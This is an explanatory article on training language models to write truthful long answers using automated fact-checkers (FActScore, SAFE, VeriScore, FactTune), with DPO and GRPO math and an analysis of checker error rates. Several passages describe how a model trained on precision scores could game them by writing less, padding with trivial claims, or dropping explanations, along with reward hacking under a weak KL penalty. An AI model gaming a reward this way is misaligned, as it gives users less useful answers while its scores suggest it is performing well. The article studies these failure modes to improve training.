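# Training language models to write truthful long answers with automated fact-checking feedback

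## How a long answer gets a factuality score and how the score trains a model

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. People ask such models for biographies, medical explanations and accounts of historical events, and the answers often contain fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Since 2023, several groups have tried to reduce hallucinations through training. A program checks the model's answers for false statements and turns the result into a score, and the training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

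A biography is harder to grade than a one-word answer because it can be partly right and partly wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three commercial systems of the time for biographies of 183 people and hired freelancers to split the answers into separate pieces of information. The answers averaged 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 pieces of information, depending on the system. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not, so even a single sentence is too large a unit to grade as true or false.

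This work is slow and expensive. The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost about $4. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) estimates about 9 minutes per biography and about $2,000 for 505 biographies. Min and colleagues calculated that having people check the 6,500 biographies in their larger comparison would have cost $26,000. Training needs thousands of graded answers, and every new experiment needs new ones, so the groups replaced the freelancers with a checker, an automated pipeline that extracts the statements, finds evidence and judges each statement.

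### One biography, ten claims

Suppose that someone asks a model for a biography of Hanna Verlund, an invented botanist, and gets this:

> Hanna Verlund (born 1931 in Uppsala) was a Swedish botanist. She studied at Lund University and took her doctorate there in 1958. She ran the university's herbarium for twenty years, described fourteen species of moss and won the Alm Medal in 1974. She died in Stockholm.

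The checker first splits the text into claims. A claim, also called an "atomic fact" in the literature, is a short statement that can be true or false on its own. A language model does the splitting, usually sentence by sentence, with a few worked examples in its prompt. Here it produces ten claims.

The score depends on how finely the checker splits an answer into claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE, an earlier checker, extracted four overlapping claims from a remark about one museum: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. SAFE also extracted opinions and jokes, which evidence can't confirm or refute. Their own checker, VeriScore, therefore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state and that evidence could confirm.

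Next, each claim has to stand alone. "She ran the university's herbarium for twenty years" doesn't identify the person or the university, so the checker needs "Hanna Verlund ran the herbarium of Lund University for twenty years". FActScore skips this step, and *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of its claims, "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which doesn't name the film. SAFE rewrites claims in a separate pass. VeriScore shows the extracting model up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so that it extracts complete claims.

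Then the checker looks for evidence. FActScore takes five passages from the Wikipedia page of the person the answer describes. VeriScore uses the claim as a Google query and collects the titles, links and snippets of up to ten results. BAFE, a checker built by Zhao and colleagues, tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that the Wikipedia page does not support.

In the last step, a model called the verifier decides whether the evidence supports the claim. In FActScore's basic design, the verifier receives the passages, the claim and the words "True or False?", and the checker compares the probabilities the verifier gives to the two answers. For Verlund, the results might be as follows.

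| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1931 | Same year | Supported |
| Born in Uppsala | Same town | Supported |
| Was Swedish | Same | Supported |
| Was a botanist | Same | Supported |
| Studied at Lund University | Same | Supported |
| Took her doctorate there in 1958 | University record gives 1961 | Unsupported |
| Ran the Lund herbarium for twenty years | Mentions the herbarium, gives no length of time | Unsupported |
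| Described fourteen species of moss | Same number | Supported |
| Won the Alm Medal in 1974 | List of winners gives 1976 | Unsupported |
| Died in Stockholm | Same city | Supported |

An unsupported claim can still be true. Verlund may well have run the herbarium for twenty years. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and was inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore therefore groups contradicted and inconclusive claims together as unsupported.

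The share of claims that the checker judges supported is the answer's factual precision. For an answer $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ and a source of evidence $C$,

$$P(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

Verlund's biography scores 7/10, or 0.7. Its hallucination rate is one minus that, 0.3. Its detail, the plain number of supported claims, is 7.

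The formula gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong medal year lowers the score as much as a wrong profession would. Trivial claims can also raise the score. If the splitter had also listed "Lund University is a university" and "Moss is a plant", the score would have risen to 9/12, or 0.75, with no change in the biography. Min and colleagues stated equal weighting as an assumption. They also assumed that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair comes reasonably close to meeting these assumptions.

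Verifiers make mistakes, but they are cheap. Zhao and colleagues measured about $0.02 and 40 seconds per answer for FActScore, and $0.07 and 7 minutes for BAFE. SAFE, which runs five searches per claim, cost $0.49 and took almost half an hour when it checked claims one at a time.

### Documents or the model's own knowledge

A checker that relies on outside documents can confirm a claim only if someone has written a document that supports it and the checker finds that document. A model's biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty contained the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Zhao and colleagues report that FActScore marked the statement unsupported because the fact appears on the film's Wikipedia page, not on Flaherty's.

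Tian and colleagues also tried a checker that uses no documents. It relies on a finding from earlier research that answers a model gives consistently tend to be right. The checker first turns each claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?". The question has to be specific, because a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, even if it had no doubt about the cello. The model then answers the question 20 times, and the checker groups the answers that match. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence, which becomes the claim's score. The long answer's score is the average over its claims.

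The biography dates Verlund's doctorate to 1958. If nine of the 20 answers give 1961, six give 1958 and five give other years, the claim scores 9/20, or 0.45, because the score is the share of answers that give the most common year, even if the biography gives a different one. The score measures how consistently the model answers the question, so a mistake that the model makes every time would score 1.0.

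Min and colleagues found a mistake of this kind when they tested the claim that a man named Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. A verifier without documents accepted the claim, apparently because of his name, but Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. A verifier with retrieved passages made the same error, so documents do not fully remove the influence of what a model already considers likely. They still help a good deal, since verifiers with retrieved passages were consistently better at spotting unsupported claims in Min and colleagues' tests than those without.

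### Preference pairs and DPO

One way to train a model on factuality scores is to turn them into preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one labelled better. Tian and colleagues sample several answers to each prompt, score them all, and label the higher-scoring answer in every possible pair as the better one. Four answers give six pairs, minus any ties. The label records only which answer scored higher, so a pair that scored 0.9 and 0.7 is treated the same as a pair that scored 0.9 and 0.1.

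Direct preference optimization, or DPO, then trains the model on the pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on language models, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of $\pi_\theta$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without this penalty, a model can drift into odd text that happens to score well (reward hacking) and lose abilities that the reward does not measure.

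This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Read backwards, the solution gives the reward in terms of the model: $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that quantity cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

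$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ the worse one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, $\sigma$ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. With $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$ it falls only to 0.63, so the model has to move much further from its starting point to satisfy the same pair. A small $\beta$ is a loose tether.

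The training also gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the model currently orders it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

DPO normally trains a model offline. The answers and labels are fixed before training begins, and the model learns from text that it or another model wrote earlier. The checker runs over the data only once.

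### Rewards and GRPO

Online training scores new answers while the model learns. The usual method in this field is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each prompt the current model writes a group of $G$ answers. The checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and GRPO compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

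If four biographies of Verlund score 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The best answer gets an advantage of about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the two in the middle get zero. Older methods needed a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group average instead. Because the advantages depend on comparing answers within the group, people often run GRPO with many more answers per prompt than other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025); *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

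Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify the verifier's mistakes. Scores of 0.68, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72 produce exactly the same advantages as the four scores above. In an answer of 50 claims, a gap of 0.02 is a single claim, which the verifier may have misjudged.

The training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big]$$

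averaged over prompts. The index $t$ runs over the words, or pieces of words, in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model now gives to that piece, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Raising the probability of an answer with a positive advantage increases the total, and so does lowering the probability of one with a negative advantage. The clip removes the gain from moving any ratio beyond $1+\varepsilon$ or $1-\varepsilon$, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model.

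The KL penalty is part of the same sum. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each piece of text as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the starting model's probability divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 when the current model has doubled the probability and 0.31 when it has halved it. The penalty is optional. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with software tools and uses a fixed rule to judge each attempt, leaves it out. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trains for factuality, keeps it to preserve the model's existing abilities.

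*DeepSeekMath* gives some evidence that training on fresh answers works better. It tested a related method that trains a model on its own correct solutions. The online version, which uses fresh solutions, did about as well as the offline version early on and clearly better later. This makes sense, since the old samples resemble the model less and less as it changes. The test used a small model and two mathematics benchmarks, where checking answers is cheap. Checking factuality costs more. For one pass over one prompt, scoring 64 answers costs about $32 with SAFE and a little over $4 with BAFE.

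### Two true claims

Suppose the model answers the same request with one sentence: "Hanna Verlund was a Swedish botanist." The checker finds two claims and supports both. Factual precision is 1.0, the hallucination rate is zero and the detail is 2, but the answer tells a reader who wanted a biography almost nothing.

If precision is the only score, DPO trains on a pair in which this sentence is preferred to the ten-claim biography. In a GRPO group with three biographies that each score 0.7, the sentence gets an advantage of +1.7 and each biography gets −0.6. Refusing to answer doesn't lower a model's FActScore, which averages only over the prompts the model answers. Min and colleagues knew this and recommended reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

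A model can also easily raise its precision by writing less. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of different lengths. In 100-word biographies, 94.5% of the claims were supported, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. They then deliberately added an error to the opening sentence to see whether it would cause more errors, but the precision of the later sentences barely changed. They attribute the drop in longer biographies to the model using its most reliable facts first and then turning to less reliable ones.

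VeriScore also counts the supported claims in an answer. It sets $K$, the number of supported claims a full answer should reach, to the median over the answers of all the models being compared. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by $K$, capped at 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. With $K = 8$, the long Verlund biography scores 0.78 and the single sentence 0.40, so the biography now ranks higher. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this measure, with GPT-5 as the model inside the checker.

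However, F1@K counts supported claims without measuring which important ones are missing. Min and colleagues print a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision. It explains that she lost her place in the succession and was declared illegitimate, but omits how she came back to take the throne. Adding three true statements about her childhood would raise its F1@K without filling that gap.

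## How often the automated fact-checkers are right

Factual precision and F1@K both depend on verdicts about individual claims, and automated checkers get a fair number of those verdicts wrong. The FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore papers each compare their checker with human judgement, but they measure different things.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Five passages from the person's Wikipedia page | Google results from five searches per claim | Up to ten Google results from one search per claim |
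| Claims that count | Every claim | Every claim that passes a relevance check | Claims about one event or state that evidence could confirm |
| Human labels | Biographies of 183 people by three systems | The FActScore labels, about 16,000 claims | 320 claims from eight kinds of prompt |
| Result | Average score within 2 points of the human score, with the best design for each system | Same verdict as the human label on 72% of claims | Same verdict as the human label on 80% of claims, with GPT-4o as verifier |

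### Comparisons with human labels

The freelancers who labelled claims for Min and colleagues had fact-checking experience, but they could use only English Wikipedia and had to mark any claim it did not mention as unsupported. Two freelancers labelled each claim in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of the claims by InstructGPT (an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT), 90% by ChatGPT and 88% by PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. About 70% of the disagreements were about claims that people can reasonably dispute, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" because he produced one music video. Even a perfect checker would therefore disagree with some of the labels.

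The 2-point figure for FActScore applies to a system's average score, and only when the design suits that system. One design used a small open model as the verifier and added a second test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and uses retrieved text to estimate how likely that word is. It put ChatGPT's precision at 58.7%, close to the human figure of 58.3%, but it put PerplexityAI's at 61.6%, well below the human figure of 71.5%. A design with ChatGPT as the verifier came close for PerplexityAI, at 72.3%, but overestimated ChatGPT's precision, at 65.1%.

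An average can be accurate even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, because wrongly accepted claims cancel out wrongly rejected ones. Min and colleagues therefore also measured how well the verifier finds unsupported claims. Their F1 score combines the share of flagged claims that are really unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags. With ChatGPT as the verifier, F1 was 88 for InstructGPT's biographies, 80 for ChatGPT's and 66 for PerplexityAI's. Flagging every claim would have scored 71, 58 and 31. The verifier did worst on PerplexityAI, which made the fewest mistakes, so a model that becomes more accurate during training moves towards the case that the verifier handles worst.

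Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) reused these labels to compare SAFE with people in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*. SAFE agreed with the freelancers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. They concluded that a checker of this kind can outperform crowd workers.

The result shows that SAFE was usually right when it disagreed with a freelancer. However, the freelancers had to rely on Wikipedia while SAFE could search the web, so SAFE would be right whenever they disagreed about a true claim that Wikipedia leaves out, even if it was no better at judging evidence. The researchers also didn't recheck the 72% of claims on which SAFE and the freelancers agreed. If all of those verdicts were right, SAFE would be wrong on about 7% of claims (24% of the remaining 28%), and any mistake it shared with the freelancers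 would raise that figure. Song and colleagues add that the comparison covers only biographies, although SAFE's builders recommend it for 38 topics. Zhao and colleagues report that their own checker, BAFE, agrees with human labels more often than SAFE does.

Song and colleagues tested VeriScore on more varied text, including history questions, explanations for lay readers and continuations of recent non-fiction books. Three annotators judged claims against the search results the checker had retrieved. All three agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they all labelled. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73.

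The researchers then compared four language models with the human labels. GPT-4o had the most balanced results, with an F1 of 0.84 on supported claims and 0.73 on unsupported ones. These scores imply that it accepted 169 of the 176 supported claims (96%) and wrongly accepted 57 of the 144 unsupported ones (40%). Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, was stricter. Its scores imply that it accepted 161 of the supported claims and 47 of the unsupported ones.

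This test isolates the checker's last step. The annotators saw the same search results as the model, so their labels show only whether those results support a claim.

Running VeriScore with commercial models cost $1,038 for 400 answers. Song and colleagues therefore trained small open models to imitate the commercial ones, so the small verifier also learned GPT-4o's mistakes. This version needed about four hours on one graphics card to extract the claims from 400 answers. A later group built a faster version for use in training.

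Checkers still make errors when they use newer models. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tested several checkers on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues' freelancers had labelled, using open models from 2026 to split the biographies into claims and judge them. VeriScore's score for a biography differed from the human score by about 9 points on average, or nearly three claims in a biography of 30 claims. The correlation was 0.88 to 0.89, so VeriScore usually ranked biographies in roughly the right order.

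Using a larger model barely changed VeriScore's average error, which was 8.8 points with a Qwen3.5 model of 35 billion parameters and 9.0 points with one of 397 billion. This suggests that much of the remaining error comes from how the checker splits the text, what evidence it retrieves, and mistakes or debatable choices in the human labels.

### Errors in extracting claims

A checker can drop a qualifier when it extracts a claim from a sentence. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the checker extracts only "France has a population of 64.5 million", the verifier may compare it with a figure that includes the overseas departments and reject it. VeriScore keeps the qualifiers in the claim, but then one wrong year makes the whole claim count as false.

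TriQua stores the core statement and lists its qualifiers separately, so an error in the year makes only one unit false, and the population figure can still be marked correct. When Liu and colleagues scored each statement and its qualifiers as a single claim, the average error was between 9 and 10 points. When they scored them separately and counted repeated units once, the average error fell to about 8 points.

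Other claims don't include enough context to show who or what they are about. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators gave three different labels to "Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo, Brazil", probably because several people have that name. The search results included a Jessica Barboza born in Venezuela. A verifier that receives only the claim can easily check the wrong person.

The rewriting step can also add or change information. Liu and colleagues used two language models to judge whether each extracted claim followed from the original text. By this measure, more than 99% of VeriScore's claims from biographies did, as did 96–97% of its claims from answers on a wide range of topics. RefChecker, which reduces every claim to a subject, a relation and an object, fell to 91–93% on the wide-ranging answers, which contain more abstract statements. Liu and colleagues treat these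 figures as comparisons between checkers because the judges were also models.

In Song and colleagues' tests, SAFE extracted opinions and personal remarks such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". In FActScore's human-labelled data, Min and colleagues checked 30 PerplexityAI claims that freelancers had marked as unsupported. Five were subjective statements, such as a journalist's praise of Boseman's achievements, and these were often copied from a source. A score that counts such statements as hallucinations penalises a model for expressing an opinion, which is a different fault from stating something false.

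Song and colleagues, who built VeriScore, asked annotators to compare its lists of claims with SAFE's for 120 texts. Only 26 of the 360 judgements favoured SAFE. The comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which could have removed some of the unsuitable claims. When they tested that check separately on 211 claims, it removed 11% of them, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant. One of these relevant claims gave the construction dates of a Sicilian castle, in an answer about how castles looked inside.

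Long answers need splitting, but finer splitting can make verdicts worse, even when each piece is accurate. Liu and colleagues also tested checkers on short claims that came with their evidence, so no search was needed. With the largest Qwen3.5 model as the verifier, judging each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2, against 85.9 for TriQua, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, judging claims whole beat TriQua by four points. A claim counts as unsupported if any piece is rejected, so each extra piece adds a chance of rejecting a true claim. When Liu and colleagues read 50 of TriQua's errors with the smaller model, they found mainly overly strict verdicts and original labels that were wrong or ambiguous.

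### Errors in finding and judging evidence

Min and colleagues sorted 30 wrong verdicts from the ChatGPT verifier with retrieved passages by cause. In 21 cases, the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In five, other passages distracted the verifier, which gave the right answer when it saw only the relevant one. Two claims depended on missing context, one label was a human mistake, and the verifier misjudged the right passage on its own in only one case. A better verifier alone would therefore not fix most of these errors. To reject the claim that an actor appeared in a film, for instance, a checker may have to read the whole page and find that the film is missing.

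Search snippets are short, so they often give fact-checkers little evidence. Song and colleagues found that snippets didn't confirm the claim "Google Angular supports dependency injection", because none of them mentioned that Google maintains Angular, a programming framework. A notice at the bottom of the full web page did. But of 15 claims that the snippets had left undecided, full pages settled only this one. Two of the others were too vague to check, and further searching found only a weak contradiction of one of the remaining 12.

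Wikipedia also leaves out some true facts, so a checker that relies on it will reject some true claims about obscure people. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support. They confirmed only three, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere, and found no support for the other 27.

More searching doesn't always bring better evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which SAFE's five searches returned repetitive and misleading snippets. SAFE wrongly concluded that the film *City of God* had been nominated for 50 Academy Awards. BAFE made a single search, processed its top five results carefully and reached the right verdict.

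A verifier can also misread evidence that is good enough to reach the right verdict. GPT-4o did this in the VeriScore test when it wrongly accepted 57 claims for which annotators had judged the same search results insufficient. People make similar mistakes. One of Song and colleagues' annotators accepted the claim that Luis Guillermo Rivera had written literary criticism, based on a page about a critic called Guillermo Sucre.

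### Checkers that use no documents

The checker that turns each claim into a question and asks the model itself can also fail when the question has several correct answers. When Min and colleagues checked claims through questions, the true claim "Samuel Oboh is an architect" became "What is Samuel Oboh's job?". The answer was "Vice President", which was also correct, but the checker rejected the claim because the answers didn't match. Asking directly whether a claim was true or false worked better in almost all their comparisons.

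Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several such methods on answers from five models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. The question method reached 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies and 0.56 to 0.59 on science and geography. A simpler method samples ten new answers to the original prompt and checks how strongly each one implies the claim. It reached 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on science and geography.

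Bouchard and colleagues trace the weakness of the question method to very small claims, such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer. The checker that Tian and colleagues used for training has the same weakness, though it asks for specific questions and samples more answers to each one.

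A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each claim in this test by comparing it with Wikipedia, so some of the measured error may come from mistakes in the labels. Bouchard and colleagues also had the model exclude subjective claims before scoring, so the test leaves out a common source of trouble.

### What the errors do to a score

Suppose that a share $p$ of an answer's claims are true. The checker passes a true claim with probability $s$ and catches a false claim with probability $c$, so it lets a false claim through with probability $1-c$. On average, the measured precision is

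$$m = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$$

The first term is the share of claims that are true and pass, and the second is the share that are false but pass anyway. With $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.7$, an answer with a true precision of 0.8 has a measured precision of $0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78$, and one with a true precision of 0.6 has a measured precision of $0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66$. The measured gap between them is 0.12, compared with a true gap of 0.20.

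These values are realistic. Claude 3 Opus's results in the VeriScore test correspond to $s = 0.91$ and $c = 0.67$, and GPT-4o's to $s = 0.96$ and $c = 0.60$, if "true" means "supported by the search results". If "true" means true in the world, $s$ would be lower wherever the search misses existing evidence.

Rearranging the formula gives $m = (1-c) + (s+c-1)\,p$, so the measured difference in precision between two answers is the true difference multiplied by $s+c-1$. With $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.7$, that factor is 0.6. With the same $s$ and $c = 0.1$, it would be zero and the scores would carry no information. The checker in the first case also overrates answers whose true precision is below 0.75 and underrates those above it. For example, a completely false answer scores 0.3 and a flawless one scores 0.9. A reported hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret as an absolute number, even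 when a comparison between two models is sound.

This shrinking alone doesn't harm the training methods described earlier. DPO uses only the order of two answers, which stays the same, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the shrinking exactly. The harm comes from the verifier's random mistakes on individual claims, which can push an answer's score well above or below its expected value. These mistakes can more easily reverse the order of two answers when the gap between their expected scores is smaller.

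If the fact-checker's mistakes are independent of one another, it ranks two 30-claim answers correctly about 87% of the time when 24 claims are true in one and 18 in the other. It ties them 6% of the time and reverses them 7% of the time. When 22 claims are true in one and 21 in the other, it ranks them correctly only about half the time and reverses them about a third of the time. DPO gives both pairs equal weight, although the second pair's label is only slightly better than chance.

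One remedy is to drop pairs whose scores are close. In a data set with equal numbers of the two kinds of pair above, about 23% of the labels would be wrong if training used every pair that is not a tie. Keeping only pairs in which the checker's counts of supported claims differ by at least four would reduce this to about 10%, but would remove nearly 60% of the pairs.

The scores of short answers vary more, so a short answer is more likely to get an extreme score by luck. With $c = 0.7$, an answer that makes two claims, both false, still has a 9% chance of a perfect score, while an answer with 21 true and nine false claims has almost no chance of one. A filter that keeps only large differences in precision would therefore select many pairs in which a very short answer beats a long one, and the model would learn to write less. Pairing answers only with others that cover about as much avoids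 this but discards still more data.

### Errors that depend on writing style

Random fact-checking mistakes weaken the training signal but don't favour any particular kind of answer, so with enough pairs of answers the model still learns to prefer truthful ones, only more slowly. Mistakes that depend on how an answer is written consistently favour the same kind of answer, so more data strengthens the model's preference for it.

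Song and colleagues describe a bias of this kind. They read 80 claims from explanatory answers and book continuations. VeriScore had accepted half of them. The accepted claims resembled encyclopaedia entries and matched the search results in wording or meaning. The rejected claims often linked two things that no single search result mentioned together. One example was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. Other rejected claims summed up a career or a historical development, which a reader would have to piece together from many documents.

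Claims from explanatory answers are also longer, averaging 12 words against 7 for biographies, and splitting them doesn't always help. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Separate evidence for the victory and for the reputation would not show that the victory strengthened the reputation.

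Suppose that the checker passes 90% of true claims in plain factual prose but only 60% in explanations, and catches 70% of false claims in both. An explanation in which 90% of the claims are true would have a measured precision of 0.57, while a plain answer in which 60% are true would have 0.66. Training on these scores would teach the model to prefer the less accurate answer and to replace explanations of causes and consequences with short, isolated facts. Its measured precision would rise while its answers became less useful and perhaps less true.

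Trivial claims can cause the opposite bias by raising a score. SAFE extracted the claim "*All My Sons* has key themes", which almost any source on the Arthur Miller play would support. Training with such a checker could teach a model to pad its answers.

The published tests are too small to measure these biases well. The VeriScore test has 320 claims from eight kinds of prompt, about 40 from each. An estimate of $s$ for one kind of prompt would be based on roughly 22 supported claims, and at that size the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 is about two claims.

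## FactTune and training on pairs of answers ranked by accuracy

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested whether training a model on scores from such imperfect checkers could reduce its false claims. They used the smallest versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, 7-billion-parameter open models that Meta released that year. One version of their method, FactTune-FS, uses scores from FActScore. The other, FactTune-MC, uses no documents and relies on how consistently a model answers questions about the claims.

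### From ten biographies to 45 pairs

The experiment covered biographies and medical questions. Tian and colleagues chose 355 well-known people, set 59 aside for testing, and had Llama-1 7B write ten short biographies of each person. They also chose 200 common medical conditions and set 50 aside for testing. GPT-3.5 wrote six questions about each condition, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?", and Llama-1 7B wrote six short answers to each question.

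Tian and colleagues chose the number of answers per prompt so that the biography and medical training sets would have about the same number of pairs. Ten biographies of each person give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set give 13,320 pairs, minus any ties. Six answers to each medical question give 15 pairs, so the 900 training questions give 13,500, again minus any ties.

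The 13,320 pairs come from only 2,960 biographies, each of which appears in up to nine pairs. The best biography in each group of ten is preferred in all nine of its pairs, and the worst is rejected in all nine. The fifth best is preferred in five and rejected in four, so training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it. Most of the signal therefore comes from the best and worst answers in each group, which the checker is less likely to have put in the wrong order than two answers with adjacent ranks in the middle.

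Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate all the sampled answers, accurate or not, which taught it the format of the task. The resulting model is the baseline in the results below. The second stage used DPO to train the baseline further on the ranked pairs. Both models learned from the same answers, so any difference between them should come from the ranking. Llama-1 generated the answers for both experiments, however, so Llama-2 apparently learned from an older model's text.

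FactTune uses the checker only during training. Afterwards the model doesn't search for sources or sample extra answers, so writing a response takes no more computation than before.

### Two ways to score an answer

For FactTune-FS, GPT-3.5 splits the answer into claims. A Llama-1 7B model that other researchers had trained for fact-checking then compares each claim with the Wikipedia article on the person or condition. The answer's score is its factual precision.

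FactTune-MC applies the question method to the same list of claims. GPT-3.5 turns the claims into questions, guided by a few examples in its prompt, such as turning "She married Bill Clinton" into "Who did Hillary Clinton marry?". Llama-1 7B then answers each question 20 times. If 14 of the answers name the same person, the claim scores 14/20, or 0.7.

Asking the model a question about each claim fixes the subject, so only the answer can vary. It would be simpler to have the model rewrite each sentence several times and check whether the versions agree, but *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which applied a similar question-based method to 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies, explains why this fails. The versions may differ because the model is unsure what to mention next, even if it is sure of every fact. For example, one version may describe the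 person's family and the next the person's profession.

The questions can also distort the score. One example question for medical claims asks whether the signs of breast cancer include a change in the size or shape of the breast. The only possible answers are yes and no, so the largest group must contain at least ten of the 20 answers. The claim therefore scores at least 0.5 even if the model is guessing, while a guess at a date might score 0.1. As a result, an answer can score higher just because GPT-3.5 turns its claims into yes-or-no questions.

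Sampling on this scale takes a lot of computation. If the training biographies contained about 26 claims each, like those from the fine-tuned Llama-1, FactTune-MC needed roughly 1.5 million short answers to score them all. But the model that writes the short answers is small and runs locally. The method also needs no reference text, so it could in principle cover subjects that Wikipedia doesn't.

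### A crude match that worked better

The program has to decide which of the 20 answers are the same. Tian and colleagues tried two methods. One ignores common words like "the" and treats two answers as the same only if the remaining words are identical. The other uses GPT-3.5 to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

They also tried two ways of turning the groups into a score, the share of the largest group and entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread. If 14 of 20 answers agree, the largest group's share is 0.7 regardless of the other six, but the entropy is 0.61 if those six agree with one another and 1.15 if they are all different. Tian and colleagues trained a model with each combination, using 12 samples per question instead of 20, and measured the share of claims that were correct.

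| Grouping and score | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, largest group | 0.840 | 0.673 |
| Same words, entropy | 0.810 | 0.711 |
| GPT-3.5's judgement, largest group | 0.794 | 0.668 |
| GPT-3.5's judgement, entropy | 0.778 | 0.661 |

The word match did better in all four comparisons, by between half a point and five points. This is surprising, because it separates answers that obviously mean the same thing. If 12 answers are "Paris", five are "Paris, France" and three are "Lyon", its largest group has 12 answers instead of 17.

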